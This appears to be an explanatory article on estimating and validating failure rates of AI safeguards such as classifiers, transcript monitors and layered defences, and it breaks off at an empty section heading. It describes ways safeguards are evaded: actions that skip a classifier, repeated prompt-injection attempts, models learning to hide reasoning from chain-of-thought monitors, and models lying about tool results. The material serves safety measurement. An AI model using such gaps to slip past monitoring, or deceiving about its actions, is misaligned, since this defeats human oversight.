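# Checking Reliability Estimates for AI Safeguards Against Field Records

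## What a reliability estimate for an AI safeguard claims

An AI safeguard is a monitor, classifier, approval step or barrier meant to stop or detect harmful behaviour by an AI system or its user. Developers usually test a safeguard before release and use the results to estimate how often it will fail. After release, real use produces a field record, which is data on failures and the amount of use in which they occurred. The estimate and the field record can be hard to compare because an estimate such as "this classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions" describes one step in a longer sequence of events, and the field record often describes a different step.

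### Kinds of safeguard

Input classifiers screen what goes into a model, such as a user's request, and output classifiers screen what comes out before it takes effect. For agents, AI models that carry out tasks using tools such as file systems and web browsers, developers also run monitors over the transcript, the running record of the agent's actions. An approval step holds back an action until a person, or another model acting in their place, approves it. A sandbox contains the agent by limiting which files and networks it can reach, whatever it attempts.

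Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offers examples of most of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which users approve each command or file change, and reports that they accept 93% of the prompts. Most prompts presumably concern harmless actions, so even a very careful user would accept most of them, and the 93% is not a failure rate. Anthropic also reports that people stop paying close attention after approving many prompts. In auto mode, a classifier therefore decides whether to allow an action before it runs, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A separate probe scans incoming files and web pages for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude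 Code* announced, so the classifier's error rates now affect a good deal of ordinary use.

Some monitors detect problems only after they have happened. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that score the record of a finished session and alert an analyst. If such a monitor has a 90% detection rate, analysts learn of 90% of hijacked sessions after they end. The alerts come too late to prevent any of the agent's actions, though they may allow someone to undo them.

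### Demands, misses and false alarms

A demand is an occasion when the safeguard should act, such as when an agent attempts a dangerous action. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate or probability of failure on demand, is the share of demands reaching the safeguard that it fails to act on. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard blocks or flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats misses as type II errors and false alarms as type I errors, as in classical hypothesis testing.

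A safeguard's rate of false alarms and its rate of missed dangerous actions trade off against each other. Auto mode's classifier has a fast first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, which stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines only the actions the first stage flags. This lowers the false alarm rate to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

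Both rates depend on the unit of counting. Anthropic counts actions, while *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* counts whole sequences and records a false alarm if the monitor flags a safe sequence at any step. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 0.4% per action would produce at least one false alarm in about 33% of harmless 100-action sessions. Two developers could therefore correctly report 0.4% and 33% for the same behaviour.

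Three more quantities relate these rates to what happens in the field. Coverage is the share of demands that reach the safeguard. Exposure is the amount of use, in actions, sessions, hours or miles, over which someone counts failures. Prevalence is how often a behaviour occurs per unit of exposure.

Leaving out exposure, here the miles driven, can reverse a comparison. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analyses reports from driverless-car tests in California, where companies log each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo logged 224 such events and Zoox 58, but Waymo's rate was 0.083 per thousand miles and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high.

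### From a miss rate to harm

How much harm occurs despite a safeguard depends on how often dangerous actions arise, what share of them reach the safeguard (coverage), what share of those it misses (the miss rate), and whether someone catches the harm later. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. With 90% coverage, 10 of the 100 never reach the safeguard. With a 10% miss rate, it misses nine of the other 90. In total, 19 dangerous actions get through, almost double the 10 a reader would expect from the miss rate alone.

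If 90% of the 999,900 harmless actions also reach the safeguard and the false alarm rate is 0.4%, it blocks about 3,600 of them. Since it makes only 81 correct blocks, about 2% of all its blocks are correct. Changing one input at a time shows which results depend on that input.

| Change to the example | Dangerous actions that get through | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
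|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 100 | 3,600 | 2.2% |
| Miss rate 5% instead of 10% | 14.5 of 100 | 3,600 | 2.3% |
| Coverage 99% instead of 90% | 10.9 of 100 | 3,960 | 2.2% |
| Ten times as many dangerous actions | 190 of 1,000 | 3,600 | 18% |
| False alarm rate 0.04% instead of 0.4% | 19 of 100 | 360 | 18% |

Even a perfect classifier, with a miss rate of zero, would leave ten dangerous actions untouched here, because they never reach it. Coverage is also the quantity that developers seem least likely to publish. In auto mode, actions on a fixed list of safe tools skip the classifier, and so do edits to files inside the user's project. Anthropic removes some broad permissions that users had granted earlier, since these would let the riskiest commands skip it as well, but concedes that any such list will be incomplete. The engineering post gives no figure for the dangerous actions that slip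 past by these routes. (The August announcement describes each tool call as going through a classifier, which would put coverage at 100%. The engineering post describes something narrower.)

The fourth quantity, later detection, can differ between the actions that bypass a safeguard and those that it misses. Write p for prevalence, c for coverage and m for the miss rate, with b and r for the shares of bypassing and missed actions that someone catches in time. Then

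harm per action = p × [(1 − c) × (1 − b) + c × m × (1 − r)]

Anthropic exempts project files because version control keeps earlier copies, so users can review and reverse a bad edit. This reasoning relies on an assumption about b. If later review caught eight of the ten bypassing actions in the example and three of the nine missed ones, eight of the original 100 would end in harm.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, sets out a similar chain for AI deployments, with expected loss as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm once the controls have acted, and the severity of that harm. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so evidence of how often a model misbehaves cannot replace evidence of how well the controls work. To measure the controls, testers have to produce the misbehaviour and observe whether the controls stop it. Srivastava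 also points out that harm can occur without any technical failure, through misuse or through a system working as intended. The framework is a specification that nobody has yet validated empirically, although this part of it is ordinary probability.

Severity matters because the 19 actions may not be equally harmful. Pan and colleagues expect most agent failures to be benign and a few to be catastrophic. If so, the number of failures is a poor guide to the damage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide the rare disasters.

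### Why most alarms can be false

The 2% figure surprises people who have seen high accuracy scores for the same kind of monitor. Psychologists call the mistake the base-rate fallacy: when the dangerous event is rare, even a small false alarm rate, applied to a huge number of harmless cases, swamps the true alarms. With coverage equal for harmless and dangerous cases, the share of correct alarms is

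p × (1 − m) / [p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f]

where f is the false alarm rate.

The effect tends not to show in published tests because so many of their samples are attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and that no evaluation varied this share. They then recalculated the results for one of their own detectors at an attack rate of 2%. The detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it separates attacks from harmless sessions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but at that attack rate it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

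The formula assumes that m and f stay constant as prevalence changes, which is doubtful. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A false alarm rate therefore depends on the population of harmless cases as well as the detector, and I see no reason to expect miss rates to transfer any better across kinds of dangerous action.

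Other tests report less severe results, but any comparison with them has to account for prevalence. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms concerned safe runs, across four pairings of a monitor with a data set. Those shares reflect the mix of safe and unsafe runs in the data sets. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can flag unethical actions before an agent carries them out, reports its results at a prevalence of 8%, which is 800 times that of the worked example. No model met both of its criteria for an informative monitor, which are that it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and that at least 70% of its flags are correct.

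How much harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal and tries another route, and the system calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, so a few thousand wrong blocks in a million actions may be tolerable. Analysts who face 44 false alerts for each true one, as in the worked example, are in a much worse position.

### The parts of a reliability claim

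Reliability engineers treat reliability as more than a percentage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the definition used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which reliability is an item's ability to perform as required for a given time and under given conditions. Pan and colleagues turn this into a three-part scheme, in which a claim needs a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the conditions of use to which the claim applies) and documented evidence.

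For the classifier in the example, the definition of failure might be "lets through a command that deletes data the user did not ask to delete". Counting only deletions that cannot be undone would give a different miss rate from the same transcripts. The envelope would name the users, the tools, the model version and whether anyone is trying to defeat the safeguard. The last item is easy to overlook. Rabanser and colleagues test agents under natural variation and incidental faults but not attacks, so their scores cannot support a claim about attackers. The evidence would include the number of demands tested, since a rate from a few dozen cases has wide error bounds.

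Evidence also becomes outdated. Pan and colleagues hold that it counts only while conditions remain materially the same, and that a change of prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow calls for retesting the affected parts. AI developers change all of these often, so a miss rate measured in spring may not apply to the product in use by autumn, even if its name is unchanged.

A claim about several safeguards together also needs evidence about how often they fail on the same cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of demands will both miss only 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail on the same cases. Safeguards failing together for a shared reason is called common-cause failure. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which the failures of agents running on the same model were correlated strongly enough to make multiplying their failure rates invalid. Auto mode's design addresses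 one shared cause. The classifier never receives the web pages or files that the agent has read, so text that hijacks the agent cannot directly mislead the classifier too. Anthropic says that getting past both layers is significantly harder than getting past either one, which is plausible, but it gives no figure.

### Validation, calibration and the state of measurement after release

Validation means checking a fixed estimate against later field data. Calibration means adjusting the estimate, or the method that produces it, in the light of such data. Suppose a developer predicts a miss rate of 10%, and over the next three months the safeguard misses 18 of 90 recorded demands, or 20%. Setting 20% beside 10% is validation, and the estimate has done badly. Raising the estimate towards 20% is calibration. The same three months cannot then serve to validate the new figure, because it would agree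 with them by construction; that takes fresh data. (Rabanser and colleagues use "calibration" in its other common sense, for whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time.)

When a safeguard has little field history, a developer may use as evidence the field record of a comparable system, which can be another product, version or installation. The more closely the two systems' failures and conditions match, the more justified this is.

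Best practices, validated methods and shared terminology for monitoring AI after release are still at an early stage, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The publication gives three purposes for measuring deployed systems: to validate that they work reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of putting AI into new settings. Its findings come from three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It puts total workshop attendance at over 250, though its counts for the individual workshops add up to 216. The findings describe what practitioners find difficult and include no measurements of how well monitoring performs.

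Several of those difficulties apply directly to safeguards. Workshop participants reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and asked for baselines, with thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and the channels for sharing them are immature. The biggest problem for a miss rate is the shortage of ground truth, meaning reliable labels for which cases were harmful. A developer can count the actions that a classifier blocked, but can count the dangerous ones it let through only if somebody finds them. Rao and colleagues also list as an open question which metrics from pre-release testing can be used after release and which have to change.

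## Calculating an estimate from tests

Ground truth is less scarce before release, because testers choose the cases and know which are harmful. But these cases may differ from the demands the safeguard will meet in use, and a miss rate from tests applies to the population the cases came from. To estimate the miss rate in use, a developer has to weight the results by the expected mix of demands and work out how strong a claim the number of cases can support.

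### Where test cases come from

Some test cases are real incidents in which an agent did something dangerous. They show what agents do without prompting from a tester, but they are usually few, include only incidents that somebody noticed, and often involve earlier models. If an earlier version of the safeguard helped to find them, they also over-represent the kinds of case it catches, which makes the estimated miss rate too low.

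Generated cases, written by people or by a language model, can be produced in any number and can cover actions that no agent has yet attempted, but they reflect what the writer thought of or what the model tends to produce. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers dispute whether generated tests for image-recognition systems resemble real use or only add variety within the range of the training data. The paper also criticises the usual practice of setting aside part of the training data for testing, because that part resembles the rest and the result often overstates accuracy in use. A safeguard classifier trained on one batch of generated attacks and tested on another from the same generator would presumably have the same problem.

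Testers can also plant harmful cases in ordinary work, for example by inserting a dangerous command into the record of a real programming session. The surrounding material is then realistic, which matters for measuring false alarms and for testing human reviewers, whose attention depends on how much harmless material they have to read. But testers still choose the planted actions, which may differ in kind and frequency from what agents do on their own.

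In adversarial testing, developers pay skilled people to get harmful behaviour past the safeguard. The results apply to attackers with similar skill, time, access and rewards. Such testing is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of attempts that succeed is a poor guide to how often the safeguard will fail in ordinary use, where many demands on it may come from an agent's own mistakes.

Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first and then the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. They also describe accelerated testing, because random tests may rarely reach the conditions that carry most of the risk. In accelerated testing, testers run more task cycles, inject errors into the inputs, or impose faults on the agent's tools and environment. Testers deliberately include more hard cases than would occur in ordinary use, so the raw miss rate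 is likely to be too high as an estimate for ordinary use.

### Weighting results by expected use

The operational profile is the mix of cases that a system meets in use. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, define it as a set of probabilities, one for each category of demand, with categories chosen so that the demands within each are about equally difficult. If category k makes up a share p(k) of demands and the safeguard misses a share m(k) of them, the overall estimate is

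m = p(1) × m(1) + p(2) × m(2) + … + p(K) × m(K)

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 300 dangerous actions, 100 of each kind.

| Kind of dangerous action | Miss rate in tests | Expected share of demands | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| Sending data outside the company | 15% | 25% | 3.75% |
| Misusing credentials | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| All | 20% (60 of 300) | 100% | 9.25% |

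The raw result of 20% reflects the tester's decision to use equal numbers, while the weighted estimate is 9%. If the mix in use turned out to be 50%, 25% and 25%, the same classifier would miss 16% of demands, and someone comparing that with the forecast might wrongly conclude that the classifier had deteriorated. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, make a similar point about software in general, noting that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

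The expected shares are themselves estimates, so Tunctürk and colleagues give a range for each share instead of a single number. If m of M logged demands fall into a category, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where the constant s sets the weight of the starting assumption. With s = 2, one credential case among 20 logged demands gives a share between 4.5% and 13.6%, while 100 among 2,000 gives 5.0% to 5.1%. A log of dangerous actions is likely to be closer in size to the first example. Ordinary sampling error adds further uncertainty.

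Sorting a log into categories can also be difficult. Tunctürk and colleagues tested models that read the official hazard statements for chemicals. They split the chemicals by how many statements the official record lists, and assumed a profile of 20% and 80%. The number of statements is part of the answer the models were supposed to find, so nobody could sort a log of new requests this way without already knowing the answers. A developer who sorts dangerous actions by how much damage they eventually caused would have the same problem.

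Another way to estimate the mix is to count a detector's flags and correct for its errors. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use a detector for unusual images to estimate how often they occur, then weight the accuracy on usual and unusual images accordingly. Their correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

share of unusual cases = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f)

where f is the detector's false alarm rate and m its miss rate. If a detector with f = 5% and m = 10% flags 10% of all inputs, about 5.9% of them are unusual. In simulated deployments on five image data sets, the resulting estimates of accuracy were typically off by between 0.01 and 0.1, which was better than conventional testing achieved.

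The correction works badly for rare events. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier with a 10% miss rate and a 0.40% false alarm rate flags about 0.409% of the actions it checks. A developer who estimated the false alarm rate at 0.41% would calculate a negative number of dangerous actions. So for the rarest and most serious demands, the profile will probably depend on judgment for some time.

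### How many cases a claim needs

If a safeguard has the same chance m of missing each of n independent cases, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the values of m that are compatible with the observed number of misses. It excludes values so low that the chance of at least that many misses would be under 2.5%, and values so high that the chance of at most that many would be under 2.5%.

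| Test result | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 10 cases | 10% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 10 misses in 100 cases | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 100 misses in 1,000 cases | 10% | 8.2% to 12.0% |

Ten times as many cases make the interval a little less than a third as wide. With 100 cases per category, as in the example above, the true rate behind the 5% estimate for deletions could easily be 2% or 10%.

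When a test produces no misses, the estimated miss rate is 0%, which is not credible, so the upper bound is the useful figure. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives the upper bound, which is the highest miss rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up.) Showing a miss rate below 10% takes 29 cases without a miss, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the test produces one miss, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 cases instead of 299.

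The 95% means that if the true miss rate were 1% or more, at most 5% of such tests would have no misses in 299 cases. As with field data, a developer who retrains the classifier after a miss has to restart the count, using fresh cases to test the new version.

The cases also have to be independent, and counts of test cases can mislead most when they are not. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine chemicals ten times each to three models. The best model made no errors in 90 runs. If those were 90 independent cases, its error rate would be below 3.3% with 95% confidence. If each chemical counts only once, the bound is 28%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, because the runs do vary, but a model that reads a page correctly once will probably do so again. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated a different kind of range, and its upper end for this model rose from 3.6% to 33.5% when they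 counted chemicals instead of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how far repeated runs of a task agree. They score each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on half of the runs of every task scores 0, though both succeed 50% of the time. A tester learns nothing new about the first agent by repeating a task. Similarly, if a developer makes 1,000 safeguard test cases by rewording 50 originals, the test may provide as much information as anywhere from 50 to 1,000 independent cases, depending on how similarly the safeguard treats the rewordings.

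### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers argued about the limits of such tests long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software for uses such as aircraft control, where the required probability of failure was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that meets the stricter figure over ten hours has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

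Finding and fixing faults during the test does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one by one and measured the failure rate each time. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required failure rate, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only another long test would reveal.

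Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which test results update a prior belief. An observer who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Establishing an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, unless the observer already had strong grounds for confidence. They find that such grounds are rare. For example, on similar assumptions, a development method that succeeded in all of its last ten projects has only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next.

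Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems whose inputs arrive slowly but take little time to test, because testing can then run much faster than real use. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach the 10⁻⁹ level, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Many AI safeguards look like candidates for this exception. Showing a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million dangerous cases without a miss, and running a classifier three million times is feasible.

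In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate and accepted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. That leaves doubt about the test equipment and the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each result was correct. For an AI safeguard, besides running the classifier, someone would have to obtain three million distinct dangerous cases in the right mix and label them all correctly. If one label in a thousand were wrong, there would be a thousand labelling errors for every miss expected at the claimed rate.

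The failure rate that a test can support depends on the system, the evidence, the confidence required and the current technology. Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 argument set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although readers have often taken it that way. They also describe two opposed groups of practitioners. One rejects failure probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. The other argues that because proof is impossible, systems can be certified without any figures. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between certification methods means asking which better ensures that accidents are rare, which is a question about probability. Their answer seems right, although it does not provide the missing data.

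Another reply is to question whether software has to be so reliable, as Bishop does in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, while accepting that testing cannot establish the level of safety that aircraft electronics need. The answer depends partly on whether later checks correct the software's failures. If later review reliably reverses 99 of every 100 missed actions, a safeguard that misses 1% leaves one dangerous action in 10,000 uncorrected, and tests of a few hundred cases on each part could support error rates of about 1%. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, although it recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators'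 plight*, Strigini (2025) still told a workshop that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

Testers can measure an AI safeguard's miss rate reasonably well with a few hundred or a few thousand independent cases if the rate is several per cent. The 1993 argument applies to AI mainly when a developer claims a very low miss rate for several safeguards together.

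### Attackers do not draw cases at random

The binomial calculation assumes that each case is drawn independently from a fixed mix of cases. An attacker can see whether an attempt failed, change the next one, and repeat whatever works. Once an attack succeeds, other people may copy it, and the relevant miss rate is the rate for that attack, which may be close to 100%. The mix of cases then depends partly on the safeguard's weaknesses.

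The best-known figures on repeated attempts come from the *Second Key Update* (2025) by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report. They cover prompt injection attacks, inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Developers reported that the success rate had been falling, but that attackers still succeeded about half the time within ten attempts.

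A 50% success rate within ten attempts is consistent with very different levels of safety, because it does not determine the rate for one attempt or for 100. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate per attempt would be 6.7%, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. The same result could also arise if half of the targets gave way at the first attempt and the other half never did, in which case the success rate would be 50% after one attempt and still 50% after 100. An attacker who learns from failures would produce yet another pattern.

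A better unit for such tests is the attacker or team. If 20 teams each spend 40 hours on a safeguard without sharing results, and none succeeds, a developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of similar teams would succeed in 40 hours. The thousands of attempts those teams made do not lower the 14% bound. The result also does not cover a team with 400 hours or one that knows more about the safeguard, so a developer making a claim about attackers has to state the effort assumed.

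### Multiplying the miss rates of layers

When two safeguards check each action and either can block it, their miss rates multiply only if their misses are independent, as in the earlier example of two monitors that each miss 10% and together miss 1%. Adding a second safeguard also increases false alarms. Two safeguards that each block 0.4% of harmless actions will together block about 0.8% if their false alarms are independent.

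To allow for common-cause failure, engineers often use a beta factor, written β, which is the share of each layer's misses that come from a cause common to both. For two layers with the same miss rate m,

joint miss rate = ((1 − β) × m)² + β × m

With m = 10% and β = 10%, the shared cause defeats both layers on 1% of demands. Each layer misses another 9% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide on 0.09² = 0.81% of demands. The total is 1.81%, nearly double the figure for independent layers. (Tunctürk and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the separate misses count only when the shared cause is absent, and which gives 1.82%.)

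| Beta factor | Two layers that each miss 10% | Three layers that each miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 1.40% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| 100% (always miss together) | 10% | 10% |

The three-layer column assumes that the shared cause defeats all three layers at once. With β = 10%, a third layer lowers the joint miss rate from 1.81% to 1.07%, and adding more layers can't lower it below 1%. Past two or three layers, a developer gains more by removing the shared cause than by adding another check of the same sort. However, β is hard to determine. Process plants can estimate it from records of past equipment failures, but Tunctürk and colleagues had no such records for language models, so they tried values from 0 to 1.

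Layers can fail together even without a shared defect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so a miss by one version suggests that the input is hard and that another version is more likely to miss it too. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are easy to catch and half are hard, and two separately built monitors each miss 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each monitor misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, they both miss the same action in 0.01% of easy cases and 3.61% of hard ones, or 1.81% overall. A beta factor of 10% gives the same figure, although these monitors share only the actions they check. Developers should combine the layers within each category of demand, then weight the results by the operational profile. If the mix shifts towards hard cases, the joint miss rate grows proportionally faster than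 the rate for either monitor alone.

### Evidence that similar systems fail together

The classic experiment is by Knight and Leveson, whose results Butler and Finelli summarise. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

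Language models built on the same base seem much more alike. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent hands its work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of a model. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. If two safeguards each missed 10% of demands and their misses overlapped this much, together they would still miss about 9.5%, so the second would add almost nothing.

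That calculation is more a warning than a forecast, because the missions measured whether agents kept to their instructions, not whether monitors caught dangerous actions. The handoff may also cause some of the overlap, since the second agent works with what it receives. The comparison between pairs of agents is therefore more informative than the 90%. Replacing one agent's model with a different one reduced the association in all six comparisons. Choosing a replacement from another company did not reduce it significantly further, contrary to what Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted. A developer who buys a second monitor from another supplier may therefore get less independence than expected.

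Different methods can also share weaknesses. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and colleagues (2026) on a system that combined three kinds of conventional machine-learning model. Joint errors were about 3.5 times as frequent as they would have been if the models' errors were independent.

Tunctürk and colleagues, by contrast, found that assuming independence made the estimate too pessimistic. They combined three different language models by majority vote and predicted the vote's error rate from the models' separate error rates, assuming independence. The predicted range was 3.6% to 6.2%, but the observed range was 1.2% to 5.0%. Under independence, the two weaker models would both have failed in about three runs, whereas the vote failed in only one of 90 runs. This is weak evidence that different models fail independently, because all seven errors by one of the weaker models came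 from a single chemical. The overlap therefore depended largely on whether the other weaker model also made errors on that chemical.

The same study shows that the step that combines verdicts can also fail. Voting protected users from the worst of the three models but did not clearly beat the best one used alone. If the voting step failed on 5% of demands, those failures would largely cancel its advantage over the middle model. Safeguards have similar weak points. For example, if the program that collects the layers' verdicts and carries out the block fails, it doesn't matter how many layers flagged the request.

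### Measuring layers together

Without an assumption about how their failures depend on each other, two layers that each miss 10% could jointly miss anything from 0% to 10%. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against using a fitted statistical model of this dependence to get a more precise estimate. If the model is wrong, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong value without revealing the mistake. They instead record how often components fail together and calculate the worst overall reliability compatible with those records. For a chain of four components, adding four more such measurements to the original ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%, which is still low but does not assume that the components fail independently.

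The simplest way to test two safeguards together is to run both on the same dangerous cases and count the cases that both miss. The rule of three then applies to the pair. If 299 independent cases produce no joint miss, the joint miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, even if each layer misses some cases on its own. A developer who wants to claim a joint miss rate of 0.01% from two layers that each miss 1% would need about 30,000 cases to confirm it directly, and might be tempted to test each layer on a few hundred cases and multiply their miss rates instead.

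Butler and Finelli show that assuming independence can make an estimated joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. Suppose each of three program versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will most likely reveal no joint failure, and someone who then assumes independence will calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour. Tests can show that components are dependent if joint failures are frequent enough to observe, but they cannot show that components are independent at very low failure rates.

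### The case for several layers

Layering is still worthwhile. In the worked example, the second layer cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1.81%, a larger gain than most developers could expect from retraining a single classifier. Bengio and colleagues call this approach defence-in-depth and illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices may cover. Their layers are model training, the classifiers and filters around the product, monitoring after release, and finally society's ability to resist and recover from harm. Safeguards that work at different stages and on different information probably share fewer causes of failure than two classifiers reading the same text, although Bengio and colleagues give no measurements of this.

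Attacks designed to break each layer in turn can defeat several layers, whose failures then have a common cause, the attacker. Layers can also weaken each other. Some developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. If they then train the model on feedback from that monitoring, it may learn to hide suspicious reasoning while still producing harmful outputs. In that case, improving the training layer would raise the monitor's miss rate. An estimate based on testing each layer separately, before the developer combines them, would not account for this effect.

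Bengio and colleagues also find important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models change faster than researchers can run realistic tests and collect systematic data. They give no miss rate for any combination of layers. Their claim that layering can offer much stronger protection is plausible, but a developer who wants to estimate how much stronger still needs to test the layers together on cases that resemble real use.

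## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real use

Developers can make test cases resemble real use by taking them from real use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this with Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers messages that users sent to an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method and its results. The method forecasts how often a model will misbehave, and so how many demands a safeguard will face, but not how many of those demands the safeguard will miss.

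Developers need to know both how often a misbehaviour occurs and what share of cases the safeguard misses. An error in the first figure changes the expected harm by the same proportion. In the study, one kind of misbehaviour was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at 35.2. The safeguard in the earlier worked example, which let through 19 of every 100 dangerous actions, would miss about 0.3 cases per 100,000 replies at the forecast rate and about 6.7 at the actual rate.

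### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
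4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze a grader for each, which is a prompt telling a language model what to look for. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The prefixes come from ordinary traffic in its actual proportions, so nobody has to guess the operational profile or weight categories of demand. However, the profile reflects recent use, and the older model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. The simulation also stops after one new reply, so it could miss misbehaviour that develops as users respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

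The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deceptive or evasive conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

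All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), API use, and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore apply to ordinary chat, where many of the most dangerous agent actions cannot occur.

### How close the forecasts came

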